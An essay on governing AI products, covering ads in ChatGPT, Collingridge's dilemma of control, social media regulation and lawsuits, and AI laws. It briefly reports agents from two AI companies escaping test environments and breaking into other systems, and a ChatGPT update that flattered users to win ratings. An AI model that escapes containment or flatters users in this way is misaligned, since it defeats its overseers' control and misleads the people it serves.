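AI companies can correct their products far more easily than most manufacturers can. A carmaker that discovers a fault has to persuade millions of owners to bring in their cars, whereas OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, with no action on their part. The same central control also makes mistakes larger. In a post copied by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI noted that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the flattering update, and that one default personality could not suit them all.

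Technical control also doesn't make users accept a change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown fond of the older model, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying users, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off, but that would have upset some of its most loyal customers.

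None of this applies to open-weight models, which their makers can't withdraw after release. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the effects it has already had. If students have spent two years letting a chatbot write their essays, replacing it with a more careful version won't teach them what they missed.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is a clear test of whether an AI company can resist an incentive, because its effects on Google and Facebook are well known. In May 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI and said that combining them with AI was uniquely unsettling. The company postponed its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land, but announced ads six weeks later.

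OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Advertising must serve OpenAI's mission, ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers must not see or buy users' conversations. Users can turn off personalized ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid option. OpenAI also says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

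ChatGPT began showing ads on February 9, 2026, to American adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about politics and health, and from accounts it believed belonged to minors.

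Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models, resigned that week and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. She doesn't consider ads immoral, and she accepts that they can fund access for people who couldn't otherwise afford AI. But users have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. Hitzig believes that advertising built on this record could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect.

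Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the business would create strong incentives to override the rules. She cited Facebook, which had promised users votes and control over their data and then dropped or weakened both promises. She also pointed to reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase the number of daily ChatGPT users. The company could encourage a daily habit without strictly breaking its promise about time spent. A person who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day adds more to daily use, and less to time spent, than a person who uses it for three hours on Sundays.

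OpenAI has publicly responded to such worries by saying that its principles haven't changed and the early results are good. In March it reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and that few people dismissed them. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI chose the measures. Trust is also an odd measure here, since people would still trust a biased answer if they couldn't tell it was biased.

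Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly since then. By the end of August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports. The ads have changed too. The table draws on OpenAI's announcements, including *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* and *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and on Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

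| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89, by OpenAI's count |
| Position | Below the answer | Also, in a test, on screen while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Choice of ad | Matched to the topic, past chats and past responses to ads | A specially built language model interprets several turns of conversation and runs auctions |
| What advertisers can measure | Total views and clicks | Also sales, by sending OpenAI their own customer data |

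None of these changes plainly breaks a principle. OpenAI had said only that it would *start* with ads below answers, and it still labels the ads and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes checks intended to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people. But each change makes the ads harder to ignore or more valuable to advertisers, which is the direction Hitzig predicted.

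The incentive is still weak compared with Google's. ChatGPT's ads earn $1 billion a year, about 1/300 of what Google's earn and less than a dollar per weekly user. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI has kept its main promises, but breaking them would have gained it little. Those promises will be better tested if ads ever pay for a large part of its computing.

Outsiders could roughly check the most important promise. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week and see whether it recommends a brand more often after that brand starts to advertise. A brand might improve its products at the same time, so they would need to track many advertisers and compare them with similar brands that never advertised. Nobody could easily run such a test on Google in 2000. OpenAI could make the ChatGPT test easier by publishing the dates of each advertiser's campaigns.

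Hitzig would go further and take some decisions away from the company. She suggests a surcharge on businesses that replace employees' work with AI, to pay for everyone else's access. She also proposes an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a cooperative that holds users' data for them, like MIDATA, a Swiss organization whose members decide whether researchers may use their health records. OpenAI could adopt any of these voluntarily, but Facebook also adopted its user votes voluntarily and later dropped them. Hitzig's own example of lasting shared control is Germany, where the law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen.

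## Whether the public can control a technology once it has spread

German law requires Siemens and Volkswagen to have workers on their boards, so the companies can't drop those seats the way Facebook dropped its user votes. The public controls products mainly through laws, lawsuits and the rules that schools and other institutions make for themselves. These tend to come after a product has spread. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that this is hard to avoid because a technology's harms are difficult to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology has become difficult to change.

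### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the argument in *The Social Control of Technology*. He started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know about the effects, and they must be able to change the technology. He thought people rarely meet both conditions at once. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that Collingridge never set out his dilemma as a formal argument, and does it for him. Roughly, it goes like this:

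1. People try to control a technology either early, by predicting its effects, or late, by reacting to them.
2. Early on, they can't know enough about the harm to justify controlling the technology.
3. Later they know about the harm, but the technology has become entrenched, so changing it is slow and expensive.
4. Control is therefore either uninformed or costly.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could have predicted smog or the harm from lead in gasoline. By 1980 both were well known, but roads, refineries, suburbs and millions of jobs depended on cars. A technology is entrenched when other things have adapted to it, so that changing it means changing them too. Entrenchment can keep a whole country from altering a technology, a broader effect than lock-in, which keeps a single user from leaving a product.

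In the passage from his book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wrote only that controlling a technology late is "costly and slow". People often overstate this conclusion. For example, Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) compares late control to putting a genie back in its bottle, which suggests that it hardly ever works.

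### Harms that people knew about early

The history of search and social networks seems to contradict the second premise. Brin and Page described the trouble with advertising in 1998. People warned Facebook about Myanmar from 2013, and Instagram's own researchers reported in 2019 that the app made some girls feel worse about their bodies. In all three cases, people knew about a danger and the company had time to act.

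A defender of Collingridge could reply that he claimed only that people know too little early on to justify control, not that they know nothing. This is a good reply for search. Brin and Page's appendix gave no idea how large the harm would be, and a legislature that banned search advertising because of the appendix might have left everyone with worse search engines.

The difficulty of forecasting is a poor defense of Facebook's conduct in Myanmar. Nobody needed a precise forecast to see that two people could not review a whole country's posts in Burmese, and hiring more reviewers would have cost Facebook very little. People need much less evidence to justify a cheap precaution like this than to justify a ban.

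Croy also objects that the dilemma treats prediction as all or nothing. Most technologies are partly predictable. An engineer in 1990 could not foresee everything about electric cars, but could foresee far more than anyone in 1908 could about cars in general. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that tests the dilemma against practice, finds that risks are harder to manage when the harm depends on how people respond to an invention and when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined, both of which are true of chatbots.

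The European Union's AI Act illustrates how hard it is to write rules for a technology early. The European Commission published its first draft in April 2021, after years of consultation. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants, and barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models.

### Entrenched products that changed

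Laws have changed many established products and industries. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required drug companies to run rigorous trials before selling a new drug. In 1959, an American or Canadian air passenger faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. That risk has since fallen more than a thousandfold, to about 1 in 29 million in recent years.

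These examples prove somewhat less than they seem to. Thalidomide was not entrenched, because doctors could stop prescribing it, but the way companies tested drugs was entrenched, and the law changed it. Air travel became safer partly because of regulation, but also because of better engines, radar and training.

Leaded gasoline, Collingridge's own example, is a harder test. American companies began selling it in 1923, and within two years several workers had died making it and doctors had warned about the effects on the public. Genus and Stirling recall that the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s was a scientist named Kehoe, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The US government began to reduce lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned it in fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the average amount of lead in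 Americans' blood fell by about four-fifths.

So the public can control an entrenched technology, and the results can be excellent. But the ban came 73 years after leaded gasoline went on sale, a delay Collingridge would have expected. Control was also easier because regulators had only one ingredient to remove, refiners had substitutes for it, and people could keep driving.

### Keeping technology correctable

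Collingridge advised people to make decisions they can easily correct, which he called corrigible, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and cheaply.

According to Genus and Stirling, David Collingridge thought technologies are hardest to correct when they take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialized infrastructure. Nuclear power stations have all these features. A system made of many small units is easier to change but loses the savings that come with size. By this standard, some parts of an AI product are easier to change than others. OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT in a day, but the data centers that run it cost billions of dollars and take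 years to build.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly quote Collingridge's dilemma but ignore most of his other work. They read him as writing about democracy as much as engineering. He distrusted experts who serve large organizations and wanted them to disagree in public. He also wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. In this view, people should judge a technology less by forecasts of its effects than by whether decisions about it are open, gradual and reversible, and whether those affected have a say. Genus and Stirling admit that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how to give those people real influence. Small steps are also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large changes soon.

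Croy has a more basic objection, which is that correctability costs money and nobody can tell how much to buy without making a prediction. Let p be the chance of a serious mistake, L the loss it would cause with a rigid design, and l the smaller loss with a correctable one. The correctable design is worth an extra cost of up to

p × (L − l)

If L is $100 million and l is $10 million, it is worth paying up to $9 million extra when p is 10 percent, but only $900,000 when p is 1 percent. Someone who can't predict anything can't estimate p or L, and so has no reason to pay either amount. Croy more modestly advises developing several versions of a technology while little is known, and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

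Trial and error also fails when the first error can't be undone. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) uses quantum computers as an example. A large one could break much of the encryption that protects communications today, and flexible design wouldn't help, because the danger comes from what the machine is for.

Harms that spread from one person or system to the next raise a similar problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares them to a pandemic, in which border closures work best at the start, when officials know least. If infections double every three days, officials who wait fifteen days for better information face 32 times as many cases. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to step in early and revise their rules as they learn more.

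Trial and error is a bad way to decide whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. It seems a reasonable way to regulate a like button, since a company can hide the counts, see what happens and bring them back.

### Social networks in law and in court

Congress passed the most important American law on social networks, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in 1996, before any of those networks existed. Under the law, a website is generally not legally responsible for what its users post. The law also protects sites that remove posts in good faith. Congress wanted small online services to be able to moderate without facing a lawsuit over everything they missed. Twenty years later, the law also protected some of the largest companies in the world.

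The United States also has a 1998 law that requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Facebook responded by barring these children, but they could get in by entering a false birth date. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its data practices, a fine that PYMNTS describes as the largest in the agency's history at the time. It followed the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an outside developer harvested data from millions of users for a political consulting firm.

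Europe relied more on general laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets companies use personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that such laws came long after companies had built their business on personal data, and that the business continued. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce the risks they create for society and to submit to audits. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue. In July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram break this law through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

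Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required major social networks to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. By August 2026, Meta had removed 756,000 Australian accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It had removed about 544,000 of those by the time the law took effect. The other 212,000 must have belonged to children whom Meta missed at first or who came back.

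These figures show that Meta is enforcing the law, but not that fewer children use social media. One child can have several accounts, and nobody can count the ones Meta hasn't found. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing on facial hair. Britain and France, which are moving toward similar limits, would do well to wait for surveys of what Australian children use and how they are doing, although even those would need a comparison with children elsewhere.

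In the United States, the courts acted before Congress did. Lawyers got around Section 230, which shields companies from liability for what users post, by suing over features the companies chose themselves, such as endless scrolling and late-night notifications. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, and a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts accepted the argument about design and let the state's case against Meta proceed. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on its apps.

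### The Meta settlement

The largest case began in October 2023, when a group of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of misleading the public about the risks. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the investigation followed newspaper reports in 2021 about what the company knew. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 and ended in its second week, when Meta settled with 47 states and four other jurisdictions. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

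PPC Land added up the payments in the court documents and got a maximum of $17.2 billion over ten years, of which $12.2 billion is guaranteed. Meta's figures of about $18 billion and 48 states include Texas, which had not signed. Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, so even the maximum would average less than 1 percent of that per year.

The design changes are likely to matter more than the money. They apply to users under 18:

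| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours across its apps, unless a parent allows more |
| Night | Block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mute them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Likes | Hide the counts, unless a parent allows them |
| Filters | Remove those that imitate cosmetic surgery |
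| Feed | Offer a newest-first feed of accounts the user follows |
| Age checks | Check every user's age, with limits on how often the method mistakes a minor for an adult |

The requirements are unusually precise, but they have large exemptions. If Meta uses another company's method to check ages, within a year that method must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two-hour limit, so a teenager who has reached it can keep watching long videos.

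Meta pays about $5 billion of the money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under similar limits and the richest of them have to make comparable payments. In that case the daily limit on each of Meta's apps also drops to one hour. This gives states that want the rest of the money a good reason to pursue Meta's competitors, and Meta a good reason to want the states to succeed. Requiring similar limits elsewhere addresses a problem with limiting Meta alone, which is that a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok.

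Some critics say the agreement requires too little. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino that his state had won stronger protections in court, including a ban on romantic or sexualized conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors. The advocacy group Fairplay objects that recommendation algorithms stay on by default and that the agreement leaves too much to parents. It also doubts that reminders to take a break will work. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) gives some support for that doubt. It reports that the states accused the head of Instagram at trial of praising an earlier reminder that very few teenagers used. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries instead that the agreement goes too far by making every adult prove their age and limiting all teenagers alike.

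Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the changes, so there are no results yet. Because the agreement applies only in the states that signed it, researchers could measure its effects by comparing changes in teenagers' sleep and mood in Georgia, which signed, with changes in neighboring Florida, which did not. Florida's own law on children's accounts would complicate the comparison but not ruin it.

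### Rules for AI products

AI companies faced binding rules much sooner. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI blocked access to the chatbot there. The authority could act so fast because the GDPR already existed. OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month. China followed in August 2023 with binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, as Kolt and colleagues note. The first American attempt was an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

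The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 but takes effect in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, began in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to examine models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start the same day, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

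The Commission may soon use its new powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps in December, because both companies' agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

American states have filled part of the gap that Congress left. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows only 72 hours for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which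 is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of them and far less for the leading companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

Lawsuits over chatbots also began early. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 and agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025. OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death,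 introduced parental controls the next month. AI companies may find it harder than Facebook did to rely on Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what other people write, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. Courts have not yet settled the question.

Schools have changed their rules on AI more than once. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, five weeks after it came out, and lifted the block that May. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that the city banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students in September 2026, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These rules are close to what Collingridge recommended, since a school district can reverse them within months. But trial and error works only if somebody checks the results, and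 a ban at school doesn't stop a student from using AI on a phone at home.

### How long the rules took

Each delay below runs from the launch of Facebook (February 4, 2004) or ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) to the date the rule took or will take effect.

| Rule | Takes effect | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | | |
| US law on children's data | April 2000 | 3.8 years *before* |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | 14.3 |
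| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | August 2023 | 19.6 |
| Australia's age limit | December 2025 | 21.8 |
| Main design changes in the Meta settlement | February 2027 | 23.1 |
| **ChatGPT** | | |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | 4.5 years *before* |
| China's rules for generative AI (ChatGPT is not offered there) | August 2023 | 0.7 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | February 2025 | 2.2 |
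| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2.7 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3.1 |
| EU AI Act, power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 3.7 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4.1 |
| EU AI Act, first postponed duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 5.0 |
| Audits in Illinois | 2028 | at least 5.1 |

The EU took 19.6 years after Facebook's launch to apply rules written for that kind of product, and 2.7 years after ChatGPT's, about seven times as fast. Legislators had clearly learned from experience. But how entrenched a product is depends on how many people rely on it, and ChatGPT spread faster than Facebook, so the AI Act's first bans were less early than they look. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users when the bans took effect. Facebook took six years to reach 400 million monthly users, in February 2010.

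An early rule may also do little. The American law on children's data was in force before Facebook existed, but states were still accusing Meta of breaking it in 2026. It applied mainly when a site knew that a user was under 13, so companies had little reason to check users' ages. The Meta settlement, 27 years later, may well do more because it sets error rates for age checks and funds an auditor to verify them.

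Rules often lack enforcement. For a year, makers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act that the Commission had no power to enforce. Governments can also postpone a rule before it applies, as the EU did with the duties for high-risk uses, or revoke one already in force, as President Trump did with Biden's order. And a rule can leave the most important decisions to the company. Belli points out that both the AI Act and SB 53 depend mainly on self-assessment, in which the developer runs the tests, chooses the method, defines the harmful behavior and publishes the result, and no outsider has to confirm it. The audits in Illinois could help if the auditors may question a company's definitions as well as check that it followed its own plan.

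### Studying a product from outside

Collingridge's third premise depends on people knowing about a technology's harms once it has spread. They usually know about the harms of a car or a drug, because doctors and accident investigators can see the damage, but most of the evidence about a social network's harms is on the company's computers.

Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, recalls that social networks began giving outside researchers access to data around then. No American law required this, so the companies could stop at any time. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how advertisers targeted political ads. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what was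 spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

The companies could point out that the data in the Cambridge Analytica affair came from an app built by a Cambridge University researcher, and Facebook cited its privacy obligations when it suspended the New York team. But that team was collecting ads from volunteers who had installed a browser extension for the purpose, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission publicly said that the agency's order did not require the suspension.

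In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives researchers investigating risks to society a legal right to study public and private data from the largest platforms. An official in the platform's home country first checks their independence and their plans for protecting the data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Meta settlement gives access to only one auditor, who may see raw data and internal documents and must publish a summary of each report. Meta has also promised a research foundation and access to data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so Meta could presumably drop it, as it dropped CrowdTangle.

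Chatbots are harder to study than social networks, even with the company's cooperation. Belli explains that outsiders can learn much about a feed by collecting the public posts it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can open test accounts and ask their own questions, but this doesn't show them how a chatbot responds to someone who has confided in it every night for a year.

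They can also ask people to donate their conversations, but donations are a poor way to find rare harms. Take the 0.15 percent of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, are unusually attached to ChatGPT. If 1,000 typical users donated their chats, researchers could expect one or two such people, and the chance of finding none at all would be

(1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 percent. They would need around 67,000 donors to find a hundred cases. In practice it would be worse, because people with the most painful conversations are probably the least willing to share them. OpenAI can search all its users' conversations for the same signs.

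Belli would prefer something like European food law, which defines "safe", makes the seller responsible for meeting that standard, and has public authorities take samples to check. Sampling food is simple because an inspector can buy it in a shop. To sample conversations, an inspector would have to get them from the company, and few people would want a government official reading their private chats with a chatbot. Instead, the authority could write the test and choose the accounts at random, and the company could run the test under an auditor's supervision and hand over only the totals. Outsiders would then have a figure that the company had not defined, without anyone outside the company having to read the chats.

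## Whether the comparison with search and social media holds for AI

Belli borrows from food law, but most people who want early rules for AI products point to social networks. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act sooner on AI. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) drew the same lesson in *To Move Forward with AI* and wanted laws that deal with a product's design, open it to outside researchers and change how its maker earns money. The value of the comparison depends on what social media and AI products have in common.

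### The argument from history

The argument has four premises:

1. Certain features of social media caused serious harm.
2. AI products share those features.
3. AI products have no new features that outweigh the shared ones.
4. Companies and governments can prevent much of this harm if they act early.

If all four are true, AI products will probably do similar harm unless somebody acts soon. But a chain of plausible premises can have a fairly unlikely conclusion. Someone who gives each of the first three a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all three are true at

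0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. That is high enough to justify a cheap precaution, though probably not a ban. AI products could also do harm in ways that have nothing to do with social media.

### Five shared features

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization made social media harmful, and that AI shares all five features.

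Sanders and Schneier think the internet came to depend on advertising more or less by accident. The early web had no easy way to charge a few cents for a page, and people expected pages to be free. Advertisers wanted to reach particular people, so social networks collected data about everyone. They cite a Consumer Reports analysis in which more than 2,200 companies tracked each user's activity on Facebook's behalf. The networks also showed people whatever kept them on the site, often something outrageous. Users who disliked this couldn't take their friends with them if they left, and a few companies came to dominate.

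| Feature | Do AI products share it? |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Some do, including ChatGPT |
| Surveillance | Yes, though users volunteer most of the information |
| Virality | Mostly not, because a chatbot's answer goes to one person |
| Lock-in | Partly: a chatbot that knows its user is harder to leave, but the user's friends don't have to move too |
| Monopolization | Not so far, since several companies have models of similar quality |

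The companies differ most on advertising. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its ads two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. By February, according to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic was using its refusal to run ads as a selling point, while Google showed ads in its AI Overviews but not in Gemini. Arguments based on advertising therefore apply better to ChatGPT and Google Search than to Claude.

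Sanders and Schneier worried most about ads inside conversations. People have learned to scroll past ads on a results page, but they can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But in September 2026 it began testing "Sponsored Agents". According to *Reimagining advertising with AI*, someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This is closer to talking with a salesperson than to getting the secretly paid recommendations that Sanders and Schneier feared, provided people remember that a business sponsors the agent.

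The comparison is weaker for virality. AI can write large numbers of false stories and run fake accounts to spread them, and researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. But those accounts needed Twitter to reach anyone. They are a reason to worry about AI's effect on social networks, but they don't show that a chatbot spreads information the way a social network does.

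### Which features did the damage

The largest social networks had all five features at once, so it is hard to tell from their history which ones caused the harm. WhatsApp lacked some of them in 2017 and 2018. It had no ads and did not rank messages by engagement, but it let people forward a message to many groups at once. In those years, mobs in India killed at least two dozen people after false rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and in July 2018 the company limited forwarding there to five chats at a time. Removing ads from a product would therefore not necessarily prevent rumors on it from leading to killings.

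ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025 and looked nothing like a Facebook feed, but its flattering update that month had a similar problem for the same reason. Both systems learned from user feedback, likes on Facebook and thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, to supply more of what people rewarded in the moment, which wasn't always good for them.

A comparison with the past is good evidence when the two cases share a cause. There should be some evidence that a feature produced the effect in the old case, and the new case should have that feature and nothing that would block the effect. WhatsApp and ChatGPT both let a person type into a box and get replies, but that similarity doesn't help predict whether ChatGPT will start a riot.

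### Appel's list of features

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI with social media more systematically. They share 12 of the 21 features it lists. Both record what users do, adapt to them over time, and make decisions through opaque processes. Unlike social media, a chatbot converses with the user, usually gives one answer at a time, and serves many purposes.

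Sharing 12 of 21 features is little evidence by itself that the comparison holds. An ordinary telephone has about half of those 12, since it also connects people in different places, lets them discuss any subject and lets them express themselves. The shared features matter only if they affect what can go wrong or what anyone can do about it.

Several differences weaken the comparison. Someone who gets ten links from a search engine can see that the sources disagree, but a chatbot's single answer can hide the disagreement. People often notice when a social network removes their posts, but they may never find out that a chatbot was trained to avoid a subject. And because a chatbot serves many purposes, a rule meant for one can interfere with the others.

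Appel thinks most of these differences are a matter of degree for regulation. That seems right for rules about audits and researchers' access, which both kinds of product need for much the same reason, but wrong for limits on how long people may use a product, because an hour of programming with AI has little in common with an hour of confiding in a chatbot.

Some of the contrasts have weakened since Appel drew them.

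| Contrast in 2024 | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Chatbot companies relied mostly on subscriptions, social networks on ads | ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026 |
| A chatbot served one person at a time | ChatGPT gained group chats in November 2025 |
| A chatbot produced nothing until someone asked | In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, which prepares daily updates for users, and Sora, an app with an endless feed of AI videos |

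AI products still differ from search engines and social networks in how they make money. OpenAI describes advertising as one part of its business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies and developers. It says people who use ChatGPT for free can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. But a company can add a feed or ads within a few months, so a law that exempts chatbots because they lack them could soon be out of date.

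Appel recommends countering bias and the appearance of it, investing in the teams that handle problems such as young people's wellbeing, funding more social research, and hiring people who know countries outside the United States. *Position* (2025), the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, keeps all four. The last recommendation is probably the easiest to defend from history, given how few people at Facebook could read Burmese.

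### Whether acting earlier would have helped

In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Napoli and Adi (2025) name three mistakes governments made with social media: treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on companies to regulate themselves, and setting up no dedicated regulator. The United States is repeating much of this with AI. It has no federal regulator for AI products, and its state laws leave most of the testing to the developers. The EU has done more, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

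Even if these were mistakes, the alternatives might not have worked. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, describe four choices that they think Americans got wrong with social media and now face again:

- Courts and federal agencies can apply existing law to AI. A Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada to a promise that its chatbot made to a customer.
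- Congress can pass a privacy law, with a right for people to move their data from one AI product to another.
- States can tax AI companies to pay for job training, schools and health services, much as Maryland taxes digital advertising.
- Users can choose alternatives such as Apertus, a free model that Switzerland developed as a public service.

Europe provides a rough test of the choice about privacy. It has had a comprehensive privacy law since 2018, but in 2026 the European Commission still accused Facebook and Instagram of addictive design. The law may have protected Europeans' data, but it evidently didn't fix the design of the feeds. Privacy rules for chatbots could likewise protect people's secrets without making them less dependent on the chatbots.

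Similarly, a tax can pay for repairing harm, but it gives a company no reason to do less harm unless the tax falls when the harm does. Switching products should work better as a remedy for chatbots than it did for social networks, because chatbots have weak network effects. Moving data should also be easier, because much of what a chatbot stores about a user is ordinary text, which the user can ask it to write out and then paste into a rival chatbot.

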